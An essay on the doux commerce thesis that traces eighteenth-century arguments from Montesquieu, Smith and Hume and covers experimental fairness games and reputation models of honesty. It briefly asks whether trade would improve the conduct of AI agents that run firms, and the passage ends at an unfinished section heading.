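# Does Commerce Civilize Conduct? The Doux Commerce Thesis, Its Evidence, and AI-Run Firms

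## What the thesis claims and how it can be tested

The doux commerce ("gentle" or "sweet" commerce) thesis is the claim that taking part in trade makes people, and the organizations they form, more honest, fair and peaceable. Versions of the idea circulated in Europe from at least the sixteenth century, and it was conventional wisdom by the time of Montesquieu and Adam Smith in the mid-eighteenth. In the nineteenth century it lost support to the opposite claim, that markets wear away the moral habits they depend on. Researchers have since looked for evidence in merchants' records, in village and laboratory experiments, and in comparisons between people who trade a lot and people who trade little. AI agents have now begun to trade and run businesses, which raises the question of how trade affects their conduct.

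The economist Albert Hirschman revived the thesis for modern readers. His *Rival Interpretations of Market Society* (1982) describes how eighteenth-century writers expected the market to make people more honest, reliable, orderly and disciplined, as well as friendlier and readier to find a middle ground between opposed opinions. These writers saw the improvement as a by-product of buying and selling that in turn helped the market run smoothly.

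### Conduct, character and outsiders

That description conflates three things that commerce might change. The first is conduct, meaning what a trader does while honesty is profitable. The second is character, meaning what the trader does when cheating would be profitable and go unnoticed. The third is the treatment of people outside the exchange.

A shopkeeper who cheats a regular customer gains a few coins, but she counts her change and talks to the neighbors, so he might lose years of her business. Giving her correct change is good conduct, but even a wholly selfish man who can do the arithmetic would do it. Suppose a tourist then buys a bottle of water on his way to the airport. He doesn't know the local coins, nobody else is in the shop, and he will never return. If the shopkeeper gives him correct change too, that is evidence of character, because fear of losing trade cannot be the reason.

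Even that is not yet evidence for doux commerce, because the shopkeeper's parents or his church may have made him honest before he began trading. For the thesis to hold, years of trading must make him treat the tourist better than he would have without them. Nobody can observe the same man with and without those years, and much of the research consists of attempts to get around that difficulty.

Early writers recognized the gap between conduct and character. The most detailed eighteenth-century account Hirschman could find comes from Samuel Ricard's technical book on commerce, which first appeared in 1704 and went through repeated editions over the next eighty years. Ricard's merchant senses that he must be honest to succeed, so he avoids vice, or at least keeps up a decent appearance "for fear of damaging his credit standing." Hirschman comments that society may have to accept some hypocrisy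 as well. That hypocrisy does not harm a customer who only wants her change, but it may harm the tourist.

A separate problem is that good conduct toward trading partners need not extend to outsiders. A merchant can pay every bill on time and keep every promise to his partners while dealing in slaves, who are not party to the contract. Hirschman observes that European commercial expansion before the Industrial Revolution was often violent and did most of its damage to societies in Africa, Asia and America. He suggests that the thesis fell out of favor when industrialization did similar damage in Europe, displacing large groups of workers and making their skills obsolete.

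### Four views of market society

In his 1982 essay, Hirschman set out to bring together theories that had developed almost entirely in isolation from one another. He sorted them by whether the market dominates a society or older, pre-capitalist forms keep their influence, and by whether the effect on market society is good or bad.

| | Good effects | Bad effects |
|---|---|---|
| The market dominates | **Doux commerce:** trading generates the honesty and trust that markets need | **Self-destruction:** markets wear away the moral habits they depend on |
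| Older forms persist | **Feudal blessings:** a pre-capitalist past leaves something valuable behind | **Feudal shackles:** old elites and values stop the market from doing its work |

The best-known modern statement of the self-destruction thesis is "The Depleting Moral Legacy," a part of *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) by the economist Fred Hirsch (not to be confused with Hirschman). Hirsch argued that a market economy depends on people telling the truth, keeping their promises and restraining themselves when nobody is checking, and that they inherited these habits from pre-capitalist societies. He thought this minimum of morality was running down, while economists had nearly always assumed it was "a kind of permanent free good," as Daly summarizes the argument in *Depletion of Moral Capital as a Limit to Growth*.

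He gave several reasons, which Hirschman sets out. The emphasis on self-interest makes it harder to secure the collective goods and cooperation that an advanced economy increasingly needs. Officials who manage the economy must care about the general interest, but a system based on self-interest has no way of producing such people. Virtues such as truth, trust and restraint also depend considerably on religious belief, which the market's individualistic and rationalistic basis undermines.

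Hirsch also gave a more specific warning, that heavy reliance on money incentives can weaken people's inner restraints until they respond only to a particular reward (Rodrigues and Carvalho, 2005, *The Continuing Relevance of Fred Hirsch's Insights on Markets and Morality*). Behavioral economists later took up this idea as "crowding out": paying people for something they used to do willingly can make them do less of it. Suppose the shopkeeper gives correct change because he thinks it right, and the shop's owner then starts paying him a bonus for every month without complaints. He may come to treat honesty as something he does for the bonus, which gives him no reason to be honest with the tourist, who won't complain.

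The weak point in Hirsch's account is that it treats morality as an inherited stock. Hirsch had criticized the economist Kenneth Arrow for treating altruism as a stock that use depletes, when it might be a flow that partly reinforces itself. Rodrigues and Carvalho point out that the same criticism applies to Hirsch's own story of a fortunate legacy from the past. If people become more honest by practicing honesty, a market that requires it every day could build it up, as the doux commerce writers expected. Hirschman took a middle position in a later essay that Rodrigues and Carvalho quote. He argued that benevolence and civic spirit atrophy when a society uses them too little and become scarce when it preaches and relies on them too much, though nobody knows exactly where either danger begins.

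Another popular argument for Hirsch's conclusion in the 1970s drew on game theory. In situations such as the prisoner's dilemma, two people who each follow their own interest both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Market societies had not obviously suffered this outcome, so proponents of the argument inferred that people had been tacitly following cooperative norms, that these norms were older than the market, and that the market was now putting them at risk. But trading might itself have produced the norms, and Hirschman found it surprising that the pessimists never connected their argument with the earlier writers who had said so.

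The feudal-shackles thesis holds that capitalism disappoints because it is too weak to overcome what survives of feudalism. Joseph Schumpeter, writing during the First World War, argued that capitalism left to itself could lead only to peace, and blamed war on a pre-capitalist taste for heroics that the bourgeoisie had failed to displace. Hirschman calls this doux commerce in disguise, because it assumes that commerce would civilize if nothing held it back. He draws the feudal-blessings thesis from Louis Hartz's *The Liberal Tradition in America* (1955), which argued that the United States lacked Europe's social and ideological diversity because it had no feudal past, and that its liberty was poorer as a result.

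Hirschman thought it "overwhelmingly likely" that doux commerce and self-destruction are both at work in the same society at the same time. Repeated dealing builds trust and some feeling for other people, but it also spreads a habit of calculation into the rest of life. Fourcade and Healy, reviewing later scholarship in *Moral Views of Market Society*, find that the rival views persist both as theories about markets and as moral arguments over them. If Hirschman is right, a single experiment in which trading makes people kinder or nastier cannot settle which view is correct. The useful findings will be about the conditions under which one effect outweighs the other.

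### The missing mechanism

Hirschman found the eighteenth-century literature "not very communicative" about how trade improves people, perhaps because the answer seemed obvious at the time. He made much the same complaint about Fred Hirsch. Rodrigues and Carvalho call that criticism pertinent but think it underestimates what Hirsch wrote about money incentives.

The omission matters because different mechanisms lead to different behavior in the shop. If the shopkeeper is honest only because known cheats lose customers, the regular customer will get the right change but the tourist may not. If years of fair dealing have made honesty a habit, both will. If honesty comes from personal contact, the tourist's treatment may depend largely on whether the two of them talk.

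Economists who favored markets were poorly equipped to fill the gap because their standard model is perfect competition, in which large numbers of anonymous buyers and sellers take the price as given and have perfect information. Hirschman points out that such a market leaves no room for bargaining, complaint or lasting relationships, so its traders never get to know each other. Social ties can form only where real markets depart from the model, as they very often do. An increase in "the market" can therefore mean different treatments with different expected effects. A weekly village market, for example, gives traders far more reason to know each other than an anonymous electronic exchange does.

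### Four games with 100 units of money

Experimenters mostly use a small set of games, played for real money, to study how people treat strangers when reputation is not at stake. The players are anonymous and usually meet only once. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich, 2010) describes the dictator, ultimatum and third-party punishment games, which Henrich and thirteen co-authors ran in fifteen societies. *Measuring Social Preferences in Developing Economies* (Bartoš and Levely, 2023) reviews the trust game, among others.

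In the **dictator game**, Player 1 receives 100 units and decides how much to give to Player 2. If Player 1 gives 30, he keeps 70 and the game ends. A player who cares only about money gives nothing. Since Player 2 can't reward or retaliate, this game comes closest to the shopkeeper alone with the tourist. Bartoš and Levely report that most players give something. Researchers usually interpret the gift as altruism, though a dislike of inequality or a wish to follow a norm could explain it too.

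The **ultimatum game** gives Player 2 a veto. Player 1 proposes a division of the 100 units, and in Henrich's version Player 2 must state in advance, in steps of ten, which offers she would accept. If she accepts 30 or more, an offer of 40 leaves Player 1 with 60 and her with 40, while an offer of 20 leaves both with nothing. A Player 2 who wanted only money would accept any positive amount, and a Player 1 who expected this would offer the smallest one. Refusing a positive offer costs Player 2 money, so her refusals measure her willingness to punish unfairness. Player 1's offer is harder to interpret, because he may be fair or may fear rejection. The dictator game helps separate these motives because Player 2 has no veto in it. If Player 1 offers 50 in the ultimatum game but gives only 10 in the dictator game, he made the larger offer mostly to avoid rejection.

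In the **third-party punishment game**, Player 1 again divides 100 units with Player 2, who can no longer veto the split. An onlooker, Player 3, starts with 50 units and may spend 10 of them to take 30 away from Player 1. If Player 1 gives 10 and keeps 90, the three players end up with 90, 10 and 50 without punishment, or 60, 10 and 40 with it. Player 3 gains nothing by punishing, so doing it indicates that she is willing to enforce a norm of sharing on behalf of a stranger. As before, the amount Player 1 gives reflects both his own fairness and his guess about the punishment.

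The **trust game** is the closest of the four to a commercial transaction. An investor with 100 units sends any part of it to a trustee, and the experimenter triples what she sends. The trustee then returns as much or as little as he likes. (In the standard version he also has money of his own, which does not affect the argument.) If the investor sends 50, the trustee receives 150. She ends with 50 if he keeps it all, or 125 if he sends back 75. A selfish trustee returns nothing, and an investor who foresees this sends nothing, so both forgo the gain. Johnson and Mislin, in a 2011 meta-analysis that Bartoš and Levely cite, found that investors around the world actually send about half of what they have and that trustees return around 37 percent of what they receive. At those rates, an investor who sends 50 gets back a little over 55, a small profit. The amount sent measures trust, mixed with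 altruism and an appetite for risk, while the amount returned measures trustworthiness, the closest any of these games comes to what eighteenth-century writers called probity, or reliable honesty in dealings.

Henrich argues that cash and anonymity make the games a good test of market norms in particular. People associate cash with buying and selling, and players can't tell whether an anonymous partner is kin, holds a higher rank or has done them favors, so they fall back on whatever rules their community has for dealing with outsiders. The main worry is the experimenter's presence. Players may doubt that their choices are really anonymous, or may give generously to impress the experimenter.

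The games also test only part of the thesis. They deliberately remove reputation, so they measure character far more than ordinary business conduct. A community whose members keep everything in the dictator game might still have many merchants who pay on time. Players also have no chance to lie about the quality of goods, and no game includes a bystander whom a deal between the other players would harm, so testing how people treat outsiders requires other kinds of evidence.

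### Traders without feelings or ties

The discussion so far has assumed that people run the business. An LLM agent is a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce language, together with the tools, memory and goal that let it act over many steps. It can read a supplier's price list, place an order, check the delivery and decide what to do about a missing box. An AI-run firm is a business in which AI agents make the operating decisions, with little or no human decision-making day to day. People may own the firm and may have set its goal, but on an ordinary day no person chooses what to charge, when to pay a supplier or whether to refund an angry customer.

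If such an agent runs the shop, keeps records and has a goal that depends on future sales, it has the same reason as the selfish shopkeeper to give the regular customer her correct change. That reason does not apply to the tourist, who is unlikely to return. Ricard's merchant was a proud man whom commerce made supple, and he feared the judgment of his acquaintances. An agent may have learned rules of fair dealing from the human writing in its training data, but then it did not learn them from its own experience of commerce. If commerce improves conduct by acting on human feelings and ties, it is unclear whether it would improve the conduct of a trader that has neither.

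## The eighteenth-century arguments and the mechanisms in them

Whether commerce could improve a trader who has no feelings or ties depends on how it improves anyone. Hirschman was right that eighteenth-century writers said little about this directly, but their books explain more than their best-known sentences suggest. Some of their explanations involve only a calculation that any selfish trader could make, while others depend on the trader acquiring a habit or caring what a stranger thinks of him.

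### Gentle manners and exact justice

Montesquieu opens his discussion of trade in *The Spirit of Laws* (1748) by calling it a cure for the most destructive prejudices. He argues that trade spreads knowledge of each nation's customs to the others, and that people become less savage by comparing them. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Enlightenment* (2023) describes *The Spirit of Laws* as a widely acknowledged influence on David Hume, Adam Ferguson and Adam Smith.

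Montesquieu argues that commerce improves *mœurs*, a French word that covers both manners and morals. Thomas Nugent's eighteenth-century English translation has "agreeable manners," while a recent Cambridge translation, *About The Laws in The Relation that they have with Commerce* (2024), has "gentle morals." The choice matters because a person can have agreeable manners and still cheat. Montesquieu adds that commercial laws corrupt the purest morals for the same reason that they refine the most barbarous, which suggests that he expected trade to move both toward a middling standard.

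He describes that standard in the next chapter. Trade, he argues, makes nations peaceful because one needs to buy and the other to sell, but it does not unite individuals in the same way. In countries where people care only for commerce (he names Holland in a footnote), they want money for even the small favors that humanity would require of them. Trade gives people a sense of "exact justice," which rules out robbery but also rules out neglecting one's own interest for someone else's sake. A shopkeeper with this sense gives a tourist exact change, but sends him away if he has run out of money and asks for a glass of tap water.

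In Book XX, Montesquieu says that hospitality is rarest in trading countries and most perfect among wandering peoples, but his evidence for this is poor. He cites Tacitus, who reported that the ancient Germans considered it a sacrilege to shut the door on any stranger. After the Germans founded kingdoms, the Burgundians fined any of their people who directed a stranger to a Roman's house instead of taking him in, and made the neighbors share the cost of putting him up. Hospitality had clearly become a burden, even though the Burgundians had not become merchants. Montesquieu reports in Book XXI that the barbarian conquests almost wiped out European commerce, so in his own example hospitality declined while trade was shrinking. He also says there that these northern peoples thought they owed shipwrecked strangers neither justice nor pity, which is hard to reconcile with the perfect hospitality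 he describes in Book XX.

Montesquieu did not expect the spirit of trade to produce exact justice without help from the law. He opposed imprisoning people for ordinary debts but approved of it for commercial ones, because merchants lend large sums for short periods and need to be repaid on time. He admired a law in Geneva that kept the children of insolvent men out of public office until they had paid their fathers' debts. He also wanted quick courts for commercial disputes, which arise every day and can't wait for elaborate procedure. If trading cities had laws like these, any unusual honesty a visitor saw in their merchants might have come from the laws.

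### Wealth that a ruler cannot seize

Montesquieu's other argument concerns the people who govern merchants. Medieval kings extorted money from Jewish lenders and traders by imprisonment and torture. He tells of one man in England whose captors pulled out a tooth a day for seven days, until he paid ten thousand marks of silver. Montesquieu says that Jews escaped this treatment by inventing the bill of exchange, though historians now regard that attribution as a legend. A bill of exchange is a merchant's written order to his correspondent in another city to pay a named person a fixed sum on a fixed date.

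If a merchant keeps his fortune as silver in his cellar, the king's officers can break in and take it. If he holds bills payable in Amsterdam instead, they find only paper that they may not be able to cash, and other merchants who hear of the raid move their business abroad. The king gains little and loses the taxes those merchants would have paid. Montesquieu inferred that sudden uses of power had become imprudent as well as horrible, and that rulers were slowly recovering from Machiavellianism. He thought it fortunate that men whose passions prompt them to be wicked should find it "to their interest to be humane and virtuous."

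This is the political form of the idea that interest can restrain passion, which Hirschman traces in his earlier work through Montesquieu and the Scottish economist Sir James Steuart. Hirschman quotes Condorcet, who wrote in the 1790s that the spirit of commerce and industry is an enemy of violence and turmoil because they drive wealth away. The argument requires only that a king notice that cruelty no longer benefits him and be calm enough to act on it, even if he becomes no kinder.

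The protection therefore covers people who can move their wealth abroad. Montesquieu's own account of Spanish America describes people who could not. He writes that the Spaniards forced the Indians to work the mines without mercy, and that shipping men from Africa to labor in mines and fields became part of European trade. (Elsewhere in the book he ridicules the usual defenses of slavery.) An enslaved miner had no wealth to move, and his owner had a financial interest in treating him cruelly.

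### Fear for one's credit

Samuel Ricard's merchant manual applies the same idea to the trader himself. Interest replaces his passions, and he learns to deliberate and to be reserved in what he says and does. But the manual's authorship is less certain than Hirschman's citation implies. He quotes the 1781 edition of Ricard's *Traité général du commerce*, which, according to its title page, was completely rewritten on a new plan by "M. de M**," probably Thomas Antoine de Marien. The passage on credit may be the reviser's work. If so, it is a late restatement of an idea that Montesquieu had already made popular, rather than a merchant's independent testimony from 1704.

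In his lectures on jurisprudence at Glasgow in the early 1760s, which survive in students' notes, Adam Smith said that probity and punctuality always follow commerce into a country. He ranked the Dutch, who traded most, as the most faithful to their word, followed by the English and then the Scots, with the remote parts of Scotland well behind its commercial parts. Smith rejected the explanation that these peoples had different natural characters. He argued that self-interest is as strong in an Englishman as in a Dutchman, but gives the Dutchman more reason to keep his word because he trades more often.

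A dealer who makes twenty contracts a day can't gain as much by cheating one customer as he would lose by looking like a cheat to the rest. If each contract earns him a pound, he loses twenty pounds for every day customers stay away, so cheating someone out of five pounds isn't worth losing even one day's business. Someone who sells one horse a year has much less to lose. Smith thought a prudent dealer would even give up money he was entitled to if claiming it might arouse suspicion.

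Smith's comparison of merchants with diplomats shows more clearly than his ranking of nations that, in his account, honesty comes from frequent dealing and not from good manners. Ambassadors came from the most polished circles in Europe, yet Smith considered them less honest than merchants. Two nations might negotiate only two or three times in a century, so a nation could gain more from one successful fraud than it lost in reputation, and an ambassador's own side praised him for it. France had had a reputation for bad faith in Britain since the reign of Louis XIV without suffering for it. Smith said that if states had to deal with each other once or twice a day, they would become as careful as merchants.

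Smith's lectures also describe merchants who kept their word without legal compulsion. In the 1730s Parliament banned contracts for the future delivery of government stock, so the courts would not enforce them. Dealers in Change Alley, London's stock market, kept making them. A man with less than a thousand pounds might contract for a hundred thousand. The dealers generally paid their losses, because anyone who refused became known as a "lame duck" and the others would no longer deal with him. According to a contemporary handbook for investors, they banished him from Jonathan's, the coffee house where they met, though he could still work as a broker elsewhere.

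Banishing bad payers can make a market more honest through reputation and selection. A dealer who pays because he fears banishment is protecting his reputation. Selection can work without making any individual more honest. Even if no dealer thought ahead, the bad payers would keep disappearing from Jonathan's, and the remaining dealers would be more reliable on average than the original group.

The same dealers lied to everyone else. Smith describes how dealers who needed prices to rise spread reports of victories or an approaching peace, and those who needed prices to fall spread reports that the war would continue. He thought this was why wartime newspapers were full of invasions that nobody had planned. Fear of losing their credit made the dealers pay each other, but it did not protect the newspaper reader who bought on a false report.

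Sir William Temple, an English ambassador to the Netherlands, had noticed something similar in the 1670s. He called the Dutch the plainest and best dealers in the world when they faced people who understood business as well as they did and could take them to court, but said they took advantage of ignorance or folly. He also thought that Dutch honesty, where it existed, came less from conscience than from a custom that the necessities of trade had introduced. People follow customs without working out each time whether doing so benefits them, but this one evidently did not extend beyond the trading community.

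Jean-Jacques Rousseau accepted much of this description but drew the opposite moral. In his *Discourse on the Sciences and Arts* (1750), he complained that politeness had become a uniform veil, behind which people hid suspicion, hatred and treachery because they no longer dared to appear as they were. Ricard's manual presents the merchant's decent exterior as a gain for society, but Rousseau considered it a loss because people could no longer see through each other as they once had.

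Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755) attacks this arithmetic. Defenders of society say that each man gains by serving others. Rousseau replied in a long note that this would be fine if men did not gain still more by harming each other. For any lawful profit, he argued, there is a larger unlawful one, so all that remains is to find a way of not getting caught. Smith translated passages from the work for the *Edinburgh Review* in 1756. His argument from twenty contracts is a good answer to Rousseau only where customers can compare notes and the dealer means to stay in business. A dealer has little to fear from a victim who doesn't realize that he has lost anything, and one who plans to retire next week has little to fear from any customer.

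### The imagined spectator

Smith gave a second account of honesty in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), which he revised until his death. Part of it resembles the lectures. In a passage added in 1790, he wrote that people in the middling and lower ranks depend for success on the good opinion of their neighbors and equals, so honesty is nearly always their best policy. He thought flattery and falsehood often do better at a royal court, because advancement there depends on pleasing a vain superior. Neighbors know a man well, so it is harder to keep up a pretense with them than with a passing customer.

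The deeper part of the theory explains why someone might be honest when no neighbor is looking. A child discovers that other people judge him, as he judges them, and learns to look at his own behavior through their eyes. He then finds that real onlookers blame him for things he did not do and praise him for things he does not deserve. So he imagines a better-informed onlooker with no stake in the matter, whom Smith called the impartial spectator. He wants this spectator's approval as well as his neighbors', because he wants to deserve praise and not just receive it. The shopkeeper would therefore be ashamed to pocket the tourist's money, even if nobody would ever know.

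Smith thought that most people follow general rules rather than consult the spectator on every occasion. They form these rules by seeing which actions others approve and detest, and they follow them even when they feel nothing in particular. He believed that discipline, education and example could bring almost anyone to a tolerable standard this way. Commerce would have to work through this process to improve character as well as conduct.

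But Smith did not say that trade in particular taught the rules. Family, school and neighborhood could all do it, and he remarked that a society could survive without affection, as a company of merchants might, because its members saw its usefulness. He also observed in the book that a distressed or angry man calms himself more in front of strangers than in front of friends, because he expects less sympathy from them. By extension, a shop full of strangers ought to be good training in self-command, though Smith did not apply the argument to shops. He came closest to joining his two accounts in his lectures, where he remarked that when most people in a country are merchants, they bring probity and punctuality into fashion, which can spread these habits to people who have never calculated their benefits.

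His friend David Hume had already described a man whom none of this would change. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), a "sensible knave" agrees that honesty is the best policy as a general rule, and follows the rule except when he can safely break it. Hume admitted that he had no argument likely to convince such a person. He could only say that decent people are too averse to treachery to be tempted by the money. The knave behaves very well in ordinary business, so nobody could tell from his accounts whether commerce had given him a conscience.

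### Conversation in towns

Hume's *Of Refinement in the Arts* (1752) explains how decent feelings might spread. When manufactures and crafts flourish, people are busy, and their minds become active in other ways too. They learn things and want to talk about them. They move to cities, join clubs, and show off their taste and wit, and men and women mix more easily. Hume thought the habit of conversing and giving each other pleasure must make them more humane.

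Hume called the link between industry, knowledge and humanity an "indissoluble chain" and thought it peculiar to polished or luxurious ages. *Hume and the Customary Causes of Industry, Knowledge and Humanity* (2021) treats these as separate claims, one about how the three are connected and one about when in history they are. The doux commerce thesis depends most on the historical claim, since its defenders have to show that people became more humane because the economy grew.

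In Hume's account, buying and selling do little to soften people directly. They pay for the town and keep its residents occupied, but the residents soften by talking to one another. A wholesaler who did all his business by letter would miss most of the benefit, and so would a trader who only agreed prices with his customers. Hume's mechanism is sympathy through contact, and a market can grow a great deal without bringing people into more contact.

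He expected the effects to reach government and war. Rulers who understand their business learn that severity drives subjects into rebellion and keeps them there by removing any hope of pardon. Soldiers treat a defeated enemy less cruelly once the battle is over. Commerce also creates a middle rank of tradesmen and merchants who are too independent to be slaves and have no hope of becoming tyrants, so they want equal laws to protect their property. That last argument relies on the merchants' interests and doesn't depend on their socializing in clubs.

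Hume was less optimistic about greed than Ricard was in his manual. He wrote that a porter who spends his money on bacon and brandy is as greedy for money as a courtier who buys champagne, and that only a sense of honor and virtue can restrain the love of money. He asserted that honor and virtue are most plentiful in ages of knowledge. His evidence was that anyone would feel safer in the hands of a French or English gentleman than in those of a Moor or a Tartar. That would not have been true of the Africans whom English gentlemen owned in Jamaica, and it compares the most privileged men of two countries with whole peoples whom Hume knew mostly by reputation.

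Smith gave two reasons to doubt that towns have such a good effect. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), he wrote that neighbors in a country village notice how a poor man behaves, but in a great city nobody does, and he is likely to neglect his conduct. The clubs can at most improve their own members. Smith also warned that when people of the same trade meet, even for amusement, the conversation usually ends in "a conspiracy against the public" or a scheme to raise prices. These traders may talk often and be very fond of each other while their customers pay more.

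Adam Ferguson, a philosopher who had served as chaplain to a Highland regiment, thought that commerce separated people. In *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767), he wrote that a man in a commercial state may become detached and solitary, competing with his fellow creatures and dealing with them as he deals with his cattle and his soil, for the profit they bring. He contrasted this with the strong attachments of poorer societies, whose members stood by each other when there was least to gain. He argued that once people feel secure in their property, they leave politics and defense to specialists, and a despot may find nobody willing to resist him. Ferguson did not deny that trade makes people punctual in paying their bills, but he thought punctuality an inadequate measure of a people.

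Hume had already answered the part of this worry about courage. He argued that civilized soldiers lose some of their anger but gain a sense of honor, which is steadier, and discipline, which matters more. The French and English were both commercial and brave, and he blamed the weakness of the Italians on their politics. Smith sided with Ferguson in his lectures. In the Jacobite rising of 1745, four or five thousand ill-armed Highlanders had occupied the improved parts of Scotland without resistance from the inhabitants, and Smith believed that only a standing army kept them from seizing the throne. A population may be peaceable because it has become gentle or because it has forgotten how to fight, and the difference would matter to a neighboring state deciding whether to attack.

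### What the work does to the worker

Smith's darkest remarks about commerce concern the division of labor, which makes a commercial society rich. A rural craftsman might be a joiner, house carpenter and cabinetmaker, so he had to think about many kinds of objects. A worker who spends his life making one-seventeenth of a pin or one-eightieth of a button has few ideas about anything else. Simple tasks also make children employable. A boy of six or seven in Birmingham could earn threepence or sixpence a day, so his parents sent him to work instead of school. When he grew up, he had nothing to amuse himself with, and because he could live on half a week's wages, he spent the rest of the week drinking.

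In *The Wealth of Nations*, Smith feared that such a worker would become incapable of generous or tender sentiments, and therefore unable to judge many of the ordinary duties of private life. Someone whose imagination has weakened will find it hard to picture an impartial spectator or to see a quarrel from the other side.

The worker who makes the pins has only one bargain, with his employer, so he has fewer chances to build a reputation among strangers than the dealer who sells them and makes twenty contracts a day. The same economy can thus make merchants more reliable and laborers more brutish, and a visitor's verdict will depend on whom he meets. Smith wanted the public to pay for schools, which implies that he did not trust commerce to repair the damage on its own.

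### Which came first

Many Scottish writers set these arguments within a four-stage history of society, in which people lived first by hunting, then herding, then farming and finally commerce. William Robertson's *View of the Progress of Society in Europe* (1769) applied the general spirit of this scheme to the end of the Middle Ages. Hirschman shows that Robertson repeated Montesquieu's line about softened manners almost word for word. Robertson also held that commerce gives every state a class of citizens whose interests make them guardians of the public peace.

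A history of stages can show that manners and trade improved together, but it has trouble showing which caused the other. Laws, religion, printing and the power of kings were also changing in the same centuries. Montesquieu himself wrote that commerce flourishes wherever manners are agreeable and that manners are agreeable wherever commerce flourishes, although Hirschman argues that he mainly meant commerce to be the cause.

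Edmund Burke reversed the causal order in his *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790). He argued that European civilization had long rested on the spirit of a gentleman and the spirit of religion. Commerce and manufacture had grown up under their protection and were perhaps only their effects. A people that destroyed its nobility and its church might therefore lose its trade too, and become both poor and savage. Fred Hirsch's argument that markets use up a moral inheritance descends from Burke's.

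Commerce has since thrived in countries that abolished their nobility and disestablished their churches, which counts against the simple form of Burke's prediction. His defenders can reply that manners outlast the institutions that produced them, so a commercial republic could rely for generations on habits it did not create. But unless they limit how long those habits can last, no amount of commercial success could refute the prediction. Burke did identify a real weakness in the case for gentle commerce. Merchants need some trust before they can start trading at a distance, so at least part of their honesty has to come from something other than commerce.

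### Five mechanisms

The texts contain five ways in which commerce could improve a trader. The mental capacities they require of him range from a little foresight to concern for other people.

| Mechanism | What commerce does | What the trader's mind must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Takes future business away from a known cheat | Foresight and a wish for future gain |
| Selection | Drives out cheats and leaves honest traders for others to copy | A way of dealing that stays much the same from one bargain to the next |
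| Interest over passion | Makes anger, pride and the love of glory expensive | Passions, and enough self-control to put gain ahead of them |
| Norm learning | Repeats fair dealing until it becomes a rule | The capacity to form a rule from practice and keep it at a cost |
| Sympathy through contact | Brings strangers together often enough to understand each other | The capacity to imagine another person's view and to care about it |

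Selection comes second, after reputation, because it can only favor traders who already deal honestly, for whatever reason, and do so consistently enough for customers to notice. Reputation can make even a man with no leaning toward honesty deal honestly. Selection does require less foresight, since a cheat can go bankrupt without expecting to.

Selection may do little to protect a tourist, because a shopkeeper who cheats only tourists keeps all his regulars and earns a little extra, so he may be the most likely to stay in business. Interest over passion stops the shopkeeper from insulting the tourist but not from keeping his change. Norm learning protects the tourist only if the shopkeeper has learned to give correct change to everyone, and not, like Temple's Dutchmen, only to people who would notice. Sympathy is unlikely to reach people the shopkeeper never meets, such as the slaves who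 grew an eighteenth-century grocer's sugar.

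## Theory: when honesty pays a trader who has no conscience

Reputation is the easiest of the five mechanisms to put into an equation, because it requires only that the trader want money and think ahead. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, assume that managers care only about wealth and "place no value on honesty per se," and that no court will enforce a promise about quality. Such managers keep their promises only to protect future sales, and simple algebra shows when those sales are worth enough to keep them honest.

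### The honesty condition

Suppose a shopkeeper earns a profit of p in each period that he deals honestly. He can also cheat for a one-time extra profit of g. He values a pound next period at d pounds now, where d is between 0 and 1. If he cheats, his customers find out with probability q, and then nobody buys from him again.

Honest trade from the next period onward is worth d·p + d²·p + d³·p and so on. Call this sum S. Multiplying S by d gives the same series without its first term, so S − d·S = d·p, and S = d·p/(1−d). Cheating loses him S with probability q. Honesty therefore pays if

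**g ≤ q·d·p/(1−d)**

which is the same as d ≥ g/(g + q·p). If p is 10 and g is 50, d must be at least 50/60, or 0.83, when customers always find out. When they find out half the time, d must be at least 50/55, or 0.91. A plan to cheat in every period until someone notices leads to the same condition.

The weight d reflects the trader's impatience and the chance that he will still be in business. If the shop has a one in ten chance of closing before the next period, d cannot exceed 0.9 even for a perfectly patient owner. When d is 0.9, this shopkeeper is honest if customers always catch him but cheats if they catch him only half the time.

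Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, derives a special case. A seller can spend e to make a product that works, which is worth 1 to a buyer who pays in advance. The seller earns 1 − e by trading honestly and saves e by cheating, but the buyer always discovers a product that doesn't work. The condition then reduces to d ≥ e.

The algebra also supports Smith's point about the dealer with twenty contracts a day. Suppose the period in the example is a year, and the shopkeeper values a pound next year at 83 pence. If customers instead come back every week and discover any cheating within the week, his honest profit per period and his gain from cheating both shrink to about a fiftieth, so d must still be at least 0.83 for honesty to pay. But at that yearly rate he values next week's pound at more than 99 pence, so he has a very strong reason to be honest.

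Temptations also vary from day to day. If d is 0.9 and dishonesty is certain to be discovered, future trade is worth 90 to the shopkeeper. He will not cheat a customer out of 50, but he will keep a lost wallet containing 100. Cabral makes a similar point about a borrower whose projects earn more in some years than in others. The lender needs him to prefer repaying even in a bad year, when he gains least from it, and so may lend him less in bad years.

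Honest goods sometimes fail too. Cabral notes that no seller would survive if customers left forever after one faulty product, but a seller would cheat if they never punished him. Suppose honest goods fail one time in ten, dishonest goods always fail, and d is 0.98. A permanent boycott after the first failure deters cheating, but honest trade is then worth only about 85 to the seller. A boycott of fifteen periods is just long enough to deter cheating and raises that value to about 219. Either way, customers sometimes punish an honest seller. They must do so even if they suspect he is innocent, because otherwise cheats would claim bad luck.

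Meeting the condition makes honesty possible but does not guarantee it. If customers expect the shopkeeper to cheat, they stay away. He then has no future trade to protect, so he may as well cheat anyone who does come in. The same people in the same market can therefore settle into trust or distrust. The theory explains how trust can last once it exists, but does not answer Burke's question of where merchants first got it.

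### A known last day

Suppose everyone knows that the shop will close after ten periods. In the tenth, the shopkeeper has no future sales to lose, so he cheats. Customers expect this and refuse to buy anything whose quality they can't check. But then nothing he does in the ninth period can affect his sales in the tenth, so he cheats in the ninth too, and customers again refuse to buy. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to every earlier period, so honest trade never begins.

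Klein and Leffler point out that the argument depends on customers knowing a date beyond which the firm will not produce. If they know only that it will close someday, the risk of closure lowers d, and honesty may still pay. Some customers will happen to buy in the final period, but buying can be worthwhile on average. If only the owner knows the date, he can deal honestly until the final period and then cheat everyone who trusts him.

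The argument also depends on everyone being certain the trader is selfish. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) cites earlier work showing that a few unusual players can greatly change a game's outcome. If some shopkeepers are honest by nature and customers can't tell which, a selfish one may gain by passing for an honest one until near the end.

### Who hears about it

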